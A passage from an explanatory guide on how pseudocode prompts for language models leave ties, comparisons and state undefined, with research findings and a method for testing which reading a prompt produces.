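| 5 | 0.20 |
| 16 | about 0.35 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

The minimum share, 0.20, means that all five answers were the same. On the graphs with 64 nodes, nearly every draw gave a new answer, and all the answers were correct. This variety comes from the algorithm and the graphs, so it should matter to anyone who has a model run Bellman-Ford. Kujawa and colleagues trained graph neural networks on these frequencies, which work directly on nodes and edges and aren't language models. The networks' answers were just as varied at 64 nodes, but only 40% to 54% were correct, depending on the sampling method.

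Combining parts of different correct answers can give an incorrect one. In the triangle, node 1 has parent 0 in half of the searches and parent 2 in the other half, while node 2 has parent 0 or parent 1 equally often. Drawing the two parents separately gives four equally likely lists. Two are correct, and the incorrect ones are [0, 0, 0] and [0, 2, 1], the second of which makes nodes 1 and 2 each other's parents. Kujawa and colleagues drew parents more carefully, but even when they used the recorded frequencies, the better of their two methods for depth-first search gave correct answers only 80% of the time for 5 nodes, 18% for 16 and 5% for 64. Merging the outputs of several runs of a prompt entry by entry could likewise give a result that no single run would produce.

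### Grading against one answer key

A grader that has only one of a problem's many correct answers will mark the other correct answers as wrong. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses test data generated from 30 textbook algorithms. To break ties, it gives every node a position value and forces the algorithms to favour the node with the smaller value wherever the choice is arbitrary. This convention gives [0, 0, 1] for the triangle.

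A common way to score such tasks is to count the entries that match the key. The correct list [0, 2, 0] matches the key [0, 0, 1] in one entry out of three, while the impossible list [0, 0, 0] matches it in two. A system that searched properly but visited the other neighbour first would therefore score lower than one that did no depth-first search.

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) turns the same data into text for language models. It takes its answers from the original benchmark, so it presumably inherits the tie-breaking convention. It accepts a final answer only if the text matches exactly. The Bellman-Ford prompt printed in the paper gives the starting node, the edge lengths and the initial parents, but no rule for ties.

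That example happens not to need a tie-breaking rule. Its answer is [0 0 0 1 2], and node 3 is at distance 1 + 2 = 3 through node 1 but 2 + 2 = 4 through node 2. If the edge between nodes 1 and 3 had length 3 instead of 2, both routes would have length 4 and [0 0 0 2 2] would be equally correct, but an exact-match check would still accept only one of the two answers. With t independent ties of this kind there are 2ᵗ correct answers, so a correct run that broke each tie at random would match the answer key with probability 1/2ᵗ, or 12.5% for three ties.

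A model can learn the tie-breaking convention if it sees enough examples. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on 10,000 prompts for each training size. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that is now old, received only two worked examples per problem and did worse. Ties may explain a little of that difference on graph problems, but they can't explain any of it on sorting, where the final array is the same however the model treats equal numbers.

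A fairer grader would check whether an answer is correct instead of comparing it with an answer key. For Bellman-Ford, it would add up the lengths of the routes. Kujawa and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to check depth-first search answers, so they had to devise a method.

### The conventions of Python

Someone who writes a prompt in Python-like notation may think that Python's rules settle these questions. In Python, `max` returns the first of several equally large items, `sorted` is stable, and a loop over a list runs from first to last. If the line about the drafts were Python, it would return draft A.

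Other languages handle ties differently. Rust's `max_by_key` returns the last of the largest items, so it would return draft C. In SQL, a query that sorts by one column can return tied rows in any order. Even in Python, two ways of sorting the drafts in descending order give different results. Sorting with the option `reverse=True` gives A, C, B, because the option keeps tied items in their original order. Sorting in ascending order and then reversing the list gives C, A, B. A loop over a Python set has no guaranteed order.

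Language models have seen a great deal of Python, and code-like notation probably makes them more likely to follow its conventions. But no interpreter enforces those conventions, and a model can break even rules that the code states outright. Jojic and colleagues print a run in which a GPT-3 model received the Python version of Bubble Sort and a list of five numbers. The code limits the outer loop to five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. The model sorted the list correctly, then continued to round 8, and it never recorded the number of swaps. Newer models follow code much better. Still, the convention about ties isn't in the prompt, so a model that ignored it wouldn't break any instruction.

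### How models choose between equal options

If neither the prompt nor the notation settles a tie, the model's own habits do. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this directly, by offering twelve models two investment portfolios with exactly the same expected return and risk. The model had to answer with the letter A or B. They scored the result with this index:

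R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

The index R is 1 for an even split and 0 when the model always chooses the same letter. The favoured letter's share of the probability is 1 − R/2. Nine of the twelve models had an average index below 0.09, so their favoured letter received more than 95% of the probability on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, with an index of 0.836 and a share of about 58% for its favoured letter.

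These models had something close to an unwritten tie-breaking rule, which differed between models. Of the seven models with published weights, all except Gemma 4 leaned towards the first option to varying degrees. If the same habits carried over to the runoff count, changing the model could change who wins the election. Relying on a model's habit would also be a poor way to break ties at random.

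Buchanan and Foster consider the habit harmless in their experiment, since both letters lead to the same portfolio. They are right about identical portfolios, but the tied candidates in the runoff are equal only in their number of ballots. The experiment also covered only models that answered in a single token without reasoning first. A model that reasons about a tie may well devise and apply a rule, though not necessarily the writer's.

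When two options differ, the effect of their order varies widely between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments in which older models chose between texts such as product descriptions and film summaries. Across 27 runs, the models chose the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 made the same set of comparisons twice in one day and chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other, so the direction and strength of a model's order preference may change between runs.

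Other experiments found a much smaller effect of position. In *PerSo* (2026), where models chose between two persuaders, 12 of the 15 models picked the first one between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three preferred the second. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models selected songs from a list, and most models chose about equally often from every position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models ten possible answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas about cultural conflict. The models leaned slightly towards the first position, but the overall effect was negligible on the usual statistical scale.

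A balanced total doesn't show that order has no effect on individual choices, however. Suppose a model always picks the first option for a share f of the pairs, always picks the second for a share s, and picks the same text in either order for the rest. If both orders are equally common, it chooses the first option at a rate of

1/2 + (f − s)/2

A rate of 50% shows only that f and s are equal. Both could be zero, or both could be 20%. Any other rate gives a minimum for the share of choices decided by order. One of the three exceptions in *PerSo* chose the second persuader 65.5% of the time, so on these assumptions order decided at least 31% of its choices. For a model that chose the first text 92.3% of the time, the minimum would be 84.6%.

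A common remedy for order effects is to present each pair in both orders and count the wins. But a model that picks the first text both times gives each text one win, so the remedy turns an order effect into a tie. In the four sets of comparisons for which *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* could separate the two cases, order decided about 42% of the items, so a prompt that compared those items in both orders would need a tie-breaking rule for that share of them.

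### Comparisons that go in a circle

Some prompts have the model compare items two at a time instead of scoring each one, with a line such as "sort the drafts using `is_better(x, y)`". Sorting assumes that the comparisons are transitive. If the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, every order of the three drafts contradicts at least one of those preferences.

The sort still produces an answer, but the answer depends on the starting order. A Bubble Sort that swaps two neighbours only when the right one is better makes no swaps on A, B, C and leaves A at the top. It also makes no swaps on B, C, A, which leaves B at the top, or on C, A, B, which leaves C at the top. The answer also depends on the algorithm. A loop that goes through A, B, C and keeps the best draft so far keeps A over B, then replaces A with C, so it returns C from the same list that the sort left with A at the top.

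Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a model's verdicts are non-transitive when it judges answers to everyday instructions. They had the judge compare answers from three systems, pair by pair and in both orders, and averaged the results. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, with the highest rate for three systems of similar quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range was 20.9% to 22.9%. Deciding the three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to guessing. Xu and colleagues found that the judge's preference for one position caused only part of the non-transitivity.

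Both judges are old, but some newer models still have the problem. Buchanan and Foster tested chains of three portfolios, in which a model had preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Four of the twelve models always preferred the first to the third as well, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the least consistent, did so in 85.7% of the chains. Portfolios are an easy case, because two numbers describe each one completely. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models chose between violations of different moral principles. For one set of violations, Llama 4's choices formed a complete ranking when the two situations came in one order and contained a cycle when they came in the other. GPT-5.2 ranked the principles consistently for the most severe violations.

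It's possible to count the circles without knowing the right ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from classical statistics. If a model compares every pair among n items and item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of circular triples is

T = C(n, 3) − Σᵢ C(sᵢ, 2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a fourth draft, D, loses to all the others, while A, B and C form a circle. The numbers of wins are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so T = 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus T divided by the largest possible number of circles. That number is 2 for four items, so the coefficient here is 0.5.

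A model with a perfect coefficient can still produce a different ranking on another run. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that shuffles the items at random and then reports comparisons that agree with the shuffle. It never produces a circle, but it gives a new ranking every time. When they had three models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, Llama's comparisons contained the fewest circles, while Qwen's rankings agreed best from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that when comparisons form circles, people's places in the list depend on how the method happens to resolve the contradictions.

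Circles can come from an undefined helper even if every reading of it is perfectly orderly. Suppose `is_better` could mean more courteous, more useful or shorter, and a model uses each meaning in a third of its runs:

| Meaning of "better" | Ranking |
|---|---|
| More courteous | A, B, C |
| More useful | B, C, A |
| Shorter | C, A, B |

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The majority results for each pair therefore form a cycle, although no single run contained one.

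There is some evidence that models' choices come from several rankings at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers A to B in 80% of runs and B to C in 70%, the condition requires it to prefer A to C in at least 80%. Choices that come from one hidden ranking with independent random noise always meet this condition, so a violation rules out that explanation. Every model tested violated it on every dataset, even when the wording and the order of presentation stayed the same. A model can violate the condition without having circular preferences. If it preferred A to C in 60% of runs, for example, it would fail the condition but still have A as a clear favourite.

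*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) mentions several ways researchers have tried to reduce non-transitive judgements when models rank documents, including combining several models' judgements and using methods based on sorting algorithms. Sorting takes fewer comparisons than checking every pair, but it skips many of the pairs that would reveal a cycle, so the resulting list can look orderly even when the judgements were inconsistent.

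Having the model give each item a mark avoids circles, because numerical order is transitive, but it brings back ties. On a whole-number scale from 1 to 10, any eleven items must include at least two with the same mark, and models that favour a few marks will produce many more ties. The writer then needs a second criterion, and perhaps a third, until no two different items remain equal.

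## State the model has to keep without being told how

Even a prompt that defines every helper and ranks every item can be incomplete, because most procedures also depend on *state*, the values carried from one step to the next. Pseudocode uses notation from ordinary code, such as `count = count + 1`, but rarely specifies what the count starts at, how long it lasts or where the model should keep it.

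### What somebody has to remember

Each of these instructions depends on a remembered value that the wording doesn't pin down:

| What has to be remembered | Wording | Input | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | "keep the highest temperature so far" | −5, −2, −9 | −2 if the record starts with the first reading, 0 if it starts at zero |
| Counter | "retry up to three times" | A request that always fails | Three attempts, or four if the first one isn't a retry |
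| Items already seen | "skip a reading within 5 of the last one" | 10, 14, 18 | Keep 10 and 18 if "last" means the last one kept, otherwise only 10 |
| Scope of a variable | "for each customer, add their complaints to `count` and report it" | Customers with 2 and 3 complaints | 2 and 3 if the count restarts, 2 and 5 if it continues |
| Position in a nested loop | "for each chapter, for each page: if it is blank, go to the next one" | A chapter whose second page of three is blank | Read page 3, or go to the next chapter |
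| Stopping condition | "correct the entries in turn until nothing changes" | A correct entry, then a wrong one | Stop at the first entry, or correct the second and go through the list again |

A prompt can leave state undefined, but a model can also lose track of state that the prompt defines clearly. In the customer example, "2 and 5" follows one reading of the prompt, while "2 and 4" is an execution error under either reading. The output doesn't always show which problem occurred, because a model could also reach "2 and 5" by restarting the count for the second customer and then counting two of that customer's complaints twice.

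### Two assignments and two results

Suppose x is 1 and y is 2, and the prompt contains these lines:

```
set x to x + y
set y to x + y
```

If the model updates the variables one after the other, x becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and then y becomes 3 + 2 = 5. If it updates both at once from their old values, each becomes 1 + 2 = 3. An answer such as x = 3 and y = 4 fits neither reading.

Most programmers would run the two lines in order, so (3, 5) is the natural result for this layout. The other reading becomes more plausible if the writer puts both changes in one sentence, such as "replace x and y with x + y". In Python, two separate lines give (3, 5), while `x, y = x + y, x + y` gives (3, 3).

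Both readings give x the same new value, but the new y is x + 2y with sequential updating and x + y with simultaneous updating. The results differ by the old value of y, so a trial that starts with y at zero won't distinguish them in the first round. Repeating the lines makes the difference grow. After three rounds from the original values, sequential updating gives (21, 34) and simultaneous updating gives (12, 12).

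The same gap is harder to notice in plain English. Suppose Anna has £100, Ben has £50, and the prompt tells each of them to give half of their money to the other. If both pay at the same time, they end up with £75 each. If Anna pays first, Ben has £100 when his turn comes and pays back £50, which leaves both where they started. If Ben pays first, Anna ends up with £62.50 and Ben with £87.50.

### Loop limits and shrinking lists

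Here is a loop that adds up the items in a list:

```
total = 0
for i from 1 to n:
    add item[i] to total
```

The prompt may not specify whether the loop includes n, or whether the first item is number 1 or number 0, as it is in Python. For the list 5, 8, 2, 9, with n = 4, the possibilities are:

| | First item is number 1 | First item is number 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The loop includes n | 5 + 8 + 2 + 9 = 24 | 8 + 2 + 9 = 19, then a fifth item that doesn't exist |
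| The loop stops before n | 5 + 8 + 2 = 15 | 8 + 2 + 9 = 19 |

Python would stop with an error at the missing fifth item, but a model would probably return 19 without comment. A model may also guess that the writer wants the whole list and return 24, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. That guess is wrong if item 0 is a column heading and the writer started at 1 to skip it.

Jojic and colleagues used both conventions in their Bubble Sort prompts. One prompt numbers the first item 1 and goes through pairs 1 to 3 of a four-item list. Another numbers the first item 0, starts the counter at 0 and ends the pass when the counter equals 3, the number of pairs. Both cover all three pairs. A prompt that mixed the two, starting the counter at 1 and ending the pass when it equals 3, would miss a pair.

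Another problem appears when a loop changes the list it is going through:

```
for each ticket in the queue:
    if the ticket is closed, remove it
```

Suppose the queue contains tickets A, B, C and D, and only C is open. A model that works from the original list removes A, B and D. A Python loop keeps track of its position in the list. It removes A from the first position, which moves B into that position, then looks at the second position and finds C. It then removes D, leaving C and the closed ticket B in the queue. A model that imitated Python exactly would therefore give an unwanted result. If the loop added items instead, for example by putting follow-up tasks at the end of a task list, it might never finish.

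### Writing the state into the text

A model can keep a value by writing it down, because its own text becomes part of its input. Jojic and colleagues compare this text to the tape of a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a long strip. Their Bubble Sort example repeats the list, the swap count and the flag on a line after every comparison, even when nothing has changed.

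Their prompts also give the reason for each change before the change. They recommend "Because 4<2 is false we swap 4 and 2" instead of "We now swap 4 and 2 because 2<4". The recommended wording makes the model evaluate the comparison before it writes the swap, rather than commit to the swap and then justify it.

Jojic and colleagues also built a prompt from fragments. It starts with a run on the list 2, 3, 1, 5 that breaks off mid-sentence after three state changes, followed by six short pieces of runs on other lists. Because these pieces don't include what came before, each state has to contain everything the procedure needs to continue. So they added the position in the list, *i*, and the number of pairs to each state.

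The earlier prompt doesn't include *i*, so the same state line appears twice during the first pass, with the list 2, 1, 3, 5, one swap and the flag set to true. The procedure has to compare the last pair after the first appearance and begin a new pass after the second, but only the surrounding text makes this clear. In the version with *i*, the position is 2 in one line and 3 in the other.

A state is complete if the instructions and the latest state are enough to work out the next step. Jojic and colleagues tested the model this way by hiding all the generated text except the latest state. With the single worked example that included *i*, the model counted swaps with 95% accuracy, compared with 100% when it could see everything. With prompts made of fragments, accuracy averaged 97% to 99%.

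Their main results come from a GPT-3 model, so they are now mostly of historical interest:

| Task | Always giving the commonest answer | Best ordinary prompt | Prompt with written states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps in Bubble Sort | 23% | 27% | 74% without *i*, 100% with it |
| Longest stretch without a repeated letter | 59% | 60% | 100% |
| Checking that brackets match | 50% | 56% | 96% |
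| Ordering five objects from clues | 20% | 32% | 76% |
| Longest common subsequence of two short strings | 44% | 11% | 93% |

Following the prompt for the ordering puzzles, the model gives every object a provisional score, checks the clues one at a time, swaps two scores whenever a clue fails, and repeats until a whole pass needs no swap. In the last task, the model finds the length of the longest series of letters that occurs in the same order in both strings.

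The jump from 74% to 100% on Bubble Sort fits the idea that a complete state helps, but the two prompts also differed in wording. Jojic and colleagues report that accuracy could vary dramatically between prompts that used the same worked example, even when they differed only slightly in spacing or phrasing. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from including *i*.

Writing out the state can also cause errors. The Bubble Sort trace contains many lines such as "Because 2<6 is true". Jojic and colleagues put up to 15 lines like this before "Because 2<1 is" and measured how likely the model was to continue with "true" or "false". After about seven lines, the two were roughly equally likely, and after more, "true" was usually more likely. The earlier lines were all correct, but their repeated pattern overrode the comparison. Hiding the older text makes this error less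 likely.

Large states also take many tokens to write out. The usual method for finding the longest common subsequence fills in a table, which has 7 × 7 = 49 cells for two six-letter strings. The method fills 36 of these cells one at a time, so writing out the whole table after each step takes 36 × 49 = 1,764 entries. For two twelve-letter strings, it takes 144 × 169 = 24,336. On a set of longer strings, most problems exceeded the model's token limit even with the older text hidden, and accuracy was 28%.

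A prompt that asks for "intermediate steps" also leaves open which steps to show. In two prompts that differed only in the input, both run at temperature 0, GPT-4, which was new at the time, showed the table only at the start and the end for one input, and showed several but not all of the steps in between for the other. GPT-4 got 49% of the short problems right when the prompt told it to run the algorithm and report the result, and 69% when the prompt also asked for intermediate steps.

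### When models skip the steps

*Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Python programs without giving them an interpreter. The simplest programs had 10 to 50 lines of additions, subtractions and assignments, and the model had to give the final value of one variable. Because the code specified every step, any wrong answer was an execution error. Most errors, including more than 95% of GPT-4's, occurred when the model wrote only the final result. This doesn't prove that skipping the steps caused the errors, since models might skip more steps on harder programs.

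A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the procedure. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to simulate sorting algorithms, it was accurate on lists of 40 numbers but wrote far fewer tokens than for shorter lists, because it had stopped simulating the algorithm and just wrote the numbers in order. On programs with deeply nested loops, GPT-4 often guessed the right result from a pattern in the code. These shortcuts are harmless if the prompt's writer needs only the sorted list, but they fail if the writer also wants the number of swaps.

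Models also fail on modified versions of well-known algorithms. La Malfa and colleagues paired five common routines with slight variations of the same length and computational complexity, such as a Bubble Sort in descending order. They used neutral function names to avoid misleading the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on the originals and much less accurate on the variations.

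La Malfa and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the model to simulate the program instruction by instruction and report the trace after each iteration. This almost always improved accuracy on the modified routines, but only slightly. Elsewhere, GPT-4 improved on straight-line programs but got worse on nested loops, where its guesses had been good. Llama 3 improved slightly on nested loops but not on straight-line programs. Requiring the steps makes a model more likely to follow the procedure, which can lower its score when a shortcut would have given the right answer.

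In *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) paired programs with stories in which people exchange goods, and read the wrong solutions to see which steps failed. GPT-4o sometimes subtracted items from one person without adding them to the other. It also merged consecutive purchases, and sometimes gave an answer before going through all the exchanges. In related tasks, after a variable had been set to zero, models went back to its old value.

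Some of these errors are easy to catch by adding up the holdings. If people only exchange goods among themselves, the total should never change, so a one-sided update makes it wrong. Likewise, Anna and Ben must have £150 between them after every payment. This check misses an exchange that the model leaves out altogether, because the total stays the same.

### Twenty-four swaps with and without written states

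*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) compares the same models with and without a written trace. The models had to track four letters in four numbered boxes through a series of swaps, each exchanging the contents of two boxes. Four letters have 4! = 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 4.2% of the time. The models wrote the full arrangement after every swap in one condition and could write only the answer in the other.

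These are the results for five sizes of Qwen3, a family of models with published weights, after instruction training:

| Parameters | 24 swaps, every state written | Four or more swaps, answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 44.7% | 5.0% |
| 4 billion | 85.0% | 4.8% |
| 8 billion | 69.3% | 5.1% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 3.9% |

The largest model was almost perfect over 24 swaps when it wrote the states. When it couldn't write anything, it was right 58% of the time with two swaps and no better than a guess with four or more. The dip at 8 billion parameters may come from the compression Xin used to fit bigger models onto one graphics card. Compressing the 4-billion-parameter model the same way lowered its result from 85.0% to 67.7%.

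Small error rates add up over a long run. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors never cancel out, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Accuracy of 85% after 24 swaps then corresponds to 99.3% per step, and would fall to about 51% after 100 swaps. At the largest model's rate, accuracy after 100 swaps would still be nearly 99%, though longer traces may cause problems that don't appear in the first 24 steps.

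Xin tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, in which the model writes at length before it answers. Frontier models are much larger and usually reason first, so they can probably handle longer sequences. Such a model may still write a trace when the prompt asks for only the answer, but the user might not see it.

A model can also keep the values correctly but lose its place in the procedure. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model trained to predict what happens when code runs. The test used sequences of 8 to 128 operations that rearrange variables, and the model's accuracy collapsed after 64 steps. When the researchers supplied the correct operation at each step, so that the model had to work out only the new state, accuracy was 90% at 128 steps. Most failures on long runs therefore came from writing the wrong next operation. A loop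 index helps to keep track of which operation comes next, although the experiment didn't test adding one.

Sometimes the next state can't be worked out from the available text. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that real programs branch on random numbers and on responses from outside services, which a model simulating the code can't see. An undefined helper creates a similar problem if the model doesn't record what the helper returns. For `if is_relevant(x): add 1 to count`, a state line with only the count doesn't show which studies the model judged relevant, so anyone continuing from that line can finish the count but can't list the studies.

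In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) varied how often a model writes its state. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. All the copies that showed their reasoning named each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". One also wrote the resulting equation, its current state, after every operation, others did so less often, and one never did. The more often a copy wrote the equation, the more accurate it was. The copy that only listed operations was no more accurate than one that answered directly.

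Describing what the model is doing is therefore a poor substitute for writing out the values, at least for a small model trained on this task. But a state doesn't always need its own line. Nadgir and colleagues also limited two larger Qwen3 models to the prompt and the most recent part of their reasoning, which was less than a tenth of the reasoning's average length. Both kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on school arithmetic problems and 65% on a set of hard science questions. The recent text evidently contained much of what the models needed, although nobody had told them to record a state.

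Larger reported gains often come from systems that do more than write down the state. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *PRIME* that average accuracy on 86 algorithmic tasks rose from 26.8% to 93.8%, and accuracy on simulating a Turing machine rose from 8.9% to 92.4%. In their system, one component proposes each step, another checks the resulting state, and a third returns to the last valid state if the check fails. The system also uses further training and a vote over several runs, so the result doesn't show what a prompt alone can do.

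Xu, Yu and colleagues tested a prompt by itself on a chess puzzle in which no two queens may attack each other. The model was given a board with every queen except the last and had to choose that queen's column. A prompt with explicit rules, a checking procedure and worked examples raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0%. But the whole board is in the input, so the model has very little state to keep. The other queens also occupy every column except one, so a model could solve the puzzle by finding the empty column.

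### Whether the trace is the state or a report of it

A trace may be the working memory that produces the answer, or a plausible account written alongside an answer the model reached some other way. Xin tested this by giving the model the beginning of a solution, with the latest arrangement changed to one that was possible but wrong, and having it continue from there. If the written arrangement were only a report, the model could ignore it and return to the right answer.

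The largest instruction-trained Qwen3 model applied the remaining swaps to the false arrangement in 99.6% of cases and gave the resulting wrong answer. No model returned to the correct sequence in more than 6% of cases. On this task, the larger models used the written arrangement as their state.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reached a compatible result by training simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On three tasks that require several explicit steps, the probes did little better than chance near the start of the reasoning and were about 97% accurate near the end. A probe can miss information that the model has, so this is weaker evidence than changing the trace and observing a different answer.

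Neither result applies to every trace. Xin chose a task that the models couldn't do without written steps, and mentions earlier work by Lanham and colleagues in which larger models' answers often depended less on such steps. Nadgir and colleagues found a clear case of steps that had little effect on the answers. They inserted random operations into the reasoning, with a 20% chance at each step. The copy that wrote every equation then gave 333 correct answers, compared with 473 for the copy that wrote none. At a 30% chance, the numbers were 190 and 428. The copy without equations did better, apparently because its answers depended less on the operations it had listed.

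The copy that wrote every equation could often recover from an inserted operation by undoing it. For example, after an inserted "add 5 to both sides", it might subtract 5 in the next step. But it also tended to carry any mistake in a written equation into later steps, so Nadgir and colleagues suggest training models to write states at moderate intervals.

### What a reader can learn from checking it

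When the steps are mechanical, a reader can check the answer from the trace alone. If the first state matches the input, every later state follows from the one before it, and the last one gives the answer, then the answer is correct for that reading of the pseudocode, even if the model guessed it first and filled in the steps afterwards. The trace also shows which reading the model followed. For example, if y changes from 2 to 3 in the two assignments above, the model updated both variables at once.

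The check has to cover every step. In Xin's experiment, everything after the false arrangement could be consistent, so a reader who checked only the last few lines could miss the error. If one step in a 24-step trace is faulty, checking five steps at random finds it with probability 5/24, about 21%. A trace that leaves out steps, like those from GPT-4 on the subsequence problems, can't pass the check.

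In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) run real programs, record the states and build the written reasoning in their training examples around them. They don't let a model make up the intermediate values, because traces written by a stronger model can contain errors that nobody notices. When a prompt has the model write its own trace, errors can also go unnoticed unless someone or something checks the trace.

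When a step depends on the model's judgement, the reader has no rule for working out the next state. Suppose a trace records a yes or no for forty studies, with a short reason for each, and ends with a count of 17 yeses. The reader can confirm the count from the trace. But the reasons may not be what led the model to its verdicts, and the reader has to read the studies to check whether the verdicts are right.

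## Testing which procedure a prompt actually produces

A full trace shows which reading of the prompt one run followed, at least where the steps are mechanical. But the next run may follow another reading, and many prompts return only an answer, without a trace. A writer can find out more by running the prompt many times on *probe inputs*, which are test inputs built so that different readings give different outputs. Much of the method below comes from software engineers, who test programs written by language models in a similar way.

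### From gaps to probe inputs

The method has six steps:

1. Mark every gap in the prompt.
2. List the plausible ways to fill each gap, and note which one is intended.
3. Build inputs on which those fillings give different outputs.
4. Work out what each reading returns for each input, by hand or with a short program.
5. Run each input many times, in a fresh conversation and with the settings that the finished system will use.
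6. Group the runs that gave the same answer, and match each group to a reading or to none.

Here is a prompt that looks for a restaurant's worst complaint:

```
for each review:
    if is_complaint(review) and it is not a repeat:
        add it to complaints
return the complaint with the fewest stars
```

A review that mixes praise and criticism may or may not count as a complaint. A "repeat" could be a second review by the same customer or a second copy of the same text. If two complaints have the same star rating, the model could return the earlier or the later one. These three gaps allow up to eight readings, but one probe per gap is enough to test them. The prompt also doesn't specify what to return if there are no complaints.

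| Probe | Reviews, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline item | 1. "Lovely food, but we waited an hour" (Ann, 2 stars); 2. "Cold soup" (Bob, 3 stars) | 1 if a mixed review is a complaint, otherwise 2 |
| Exact tie | 1. "Cold soup" (Ann, 1 star); 2. "Rude waiter" (Bob, 1 star) | 1 if the earlier complaint wins, 2 if the later one does |
| The same tie in reverse | 1. "Rude waiter" (Bob, 1 star); 2. "Cold soup" (Ann, 1 star) | The same position as before, if position decides |
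| Repeated item | 1. "Cold soup" (Ann, 2 stars); 2. "Rude waiter" (Ann, 1 star) | 1 if the customer makes it a repeat, 2 if the text does |
| Empty list | None | Nothing, or a message |
| Control | 1. "Cold soup" (Ann, 1 star); 2. "Wonderful evening" (Bob, 5 stars) | 1 under every reading |

Reversing the order of the tied complaints tests whether position decides the tie. If the model returns "Cold soup" when it comes first, it seems to favour the earlier complaint. But if it also returns "Cold soup" when it comes second, position isn't deciding the tie, and the model may be ranking cold soup as worse than a rude waiter. The prompt permits that rule too, even though the writer forgot to list it, so a group that matches no listed reading isn't necessarily an execution error.

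A model can help list the fillings, but the writer shouldn't rely on it alone. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them. On algorithmic tasks with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1 at recognising answers. Their scores for listing them were 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively. Switching reasoning on closed most of this gap.

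### Grouping the outputs

Some probes test two gaps at once. In this one, all four reviews are clearly complaints:

| Review | Customer | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Cold soup | 2 |
| 2 | Bob | Dirty table | 2 |
| 3 | Ann | Rude waiter | 1 |
| 4 | Bob | Loud music | 1 |

If a second review by the same customer counts as a repeat, reviews 3 and 4 drop out, and 1 and 2 tie. If only copied text counts as a repeat, all four stay, and 3 and 4 tie. Each tie can go to the earlier or the later complaint, so the four combinations of repeat definition and tie-breaking rule return four different reviews.

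Suppose 20 runs return review 1 eleven times, review 3 six times and review 2 three times. Then the model treated a second review by the same customer as a repeat in 14 runs, and favoured the earlier complaint in 17. To get these counts, the writer has to treat "1", "Review 1" and "Ann's cold soup" as the same answer. This is easy here but takes judgement when the output is a paragraph.

*Entropy* summarises how evenly the runs spread over the groups:

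H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs in group i. The shares in the example are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, so H = 0.474 + 0.521 + 0.411 ≈ 1.41 bits. Three equal groups would give 1.58 bits, and 20 identical answers would give 0.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on which group is right or whether each group reflects a reading of the prompt. Suppose the list also contained a five-star rave, and the last three runs had returned the rave instead of review 2. The entropy would still be 1.41 bits, but those three runs would be execution errors. Excluding them leaves 17 runs split 11 to 6, which gives 0.94 bits. The writer should therefore match the groups to readings before calculating entropy.

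### When all the runs agree

Twenty identical answers don't rule out a second reading of the prompt. If the model follows another reading in 10% of runs, the chance that 20 runs all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A 95% chance of seeing that reading at least once requires 29 runs, or 59 if the model follows it in 5% of runs.

No number of runs would reveal a default that the model always follows but the writer never intended. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case from tests of programming task descriptions. The researchers had a model write 20 programs for each description and ran them on test inputs the same model had generated. They grouped programs with identical outputs into *semantic clusters* and calculated the entropy over the clusters. An earlier tool, ClarifyGPT, treats a description as ambiguous whenever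 this entropy is above zero.

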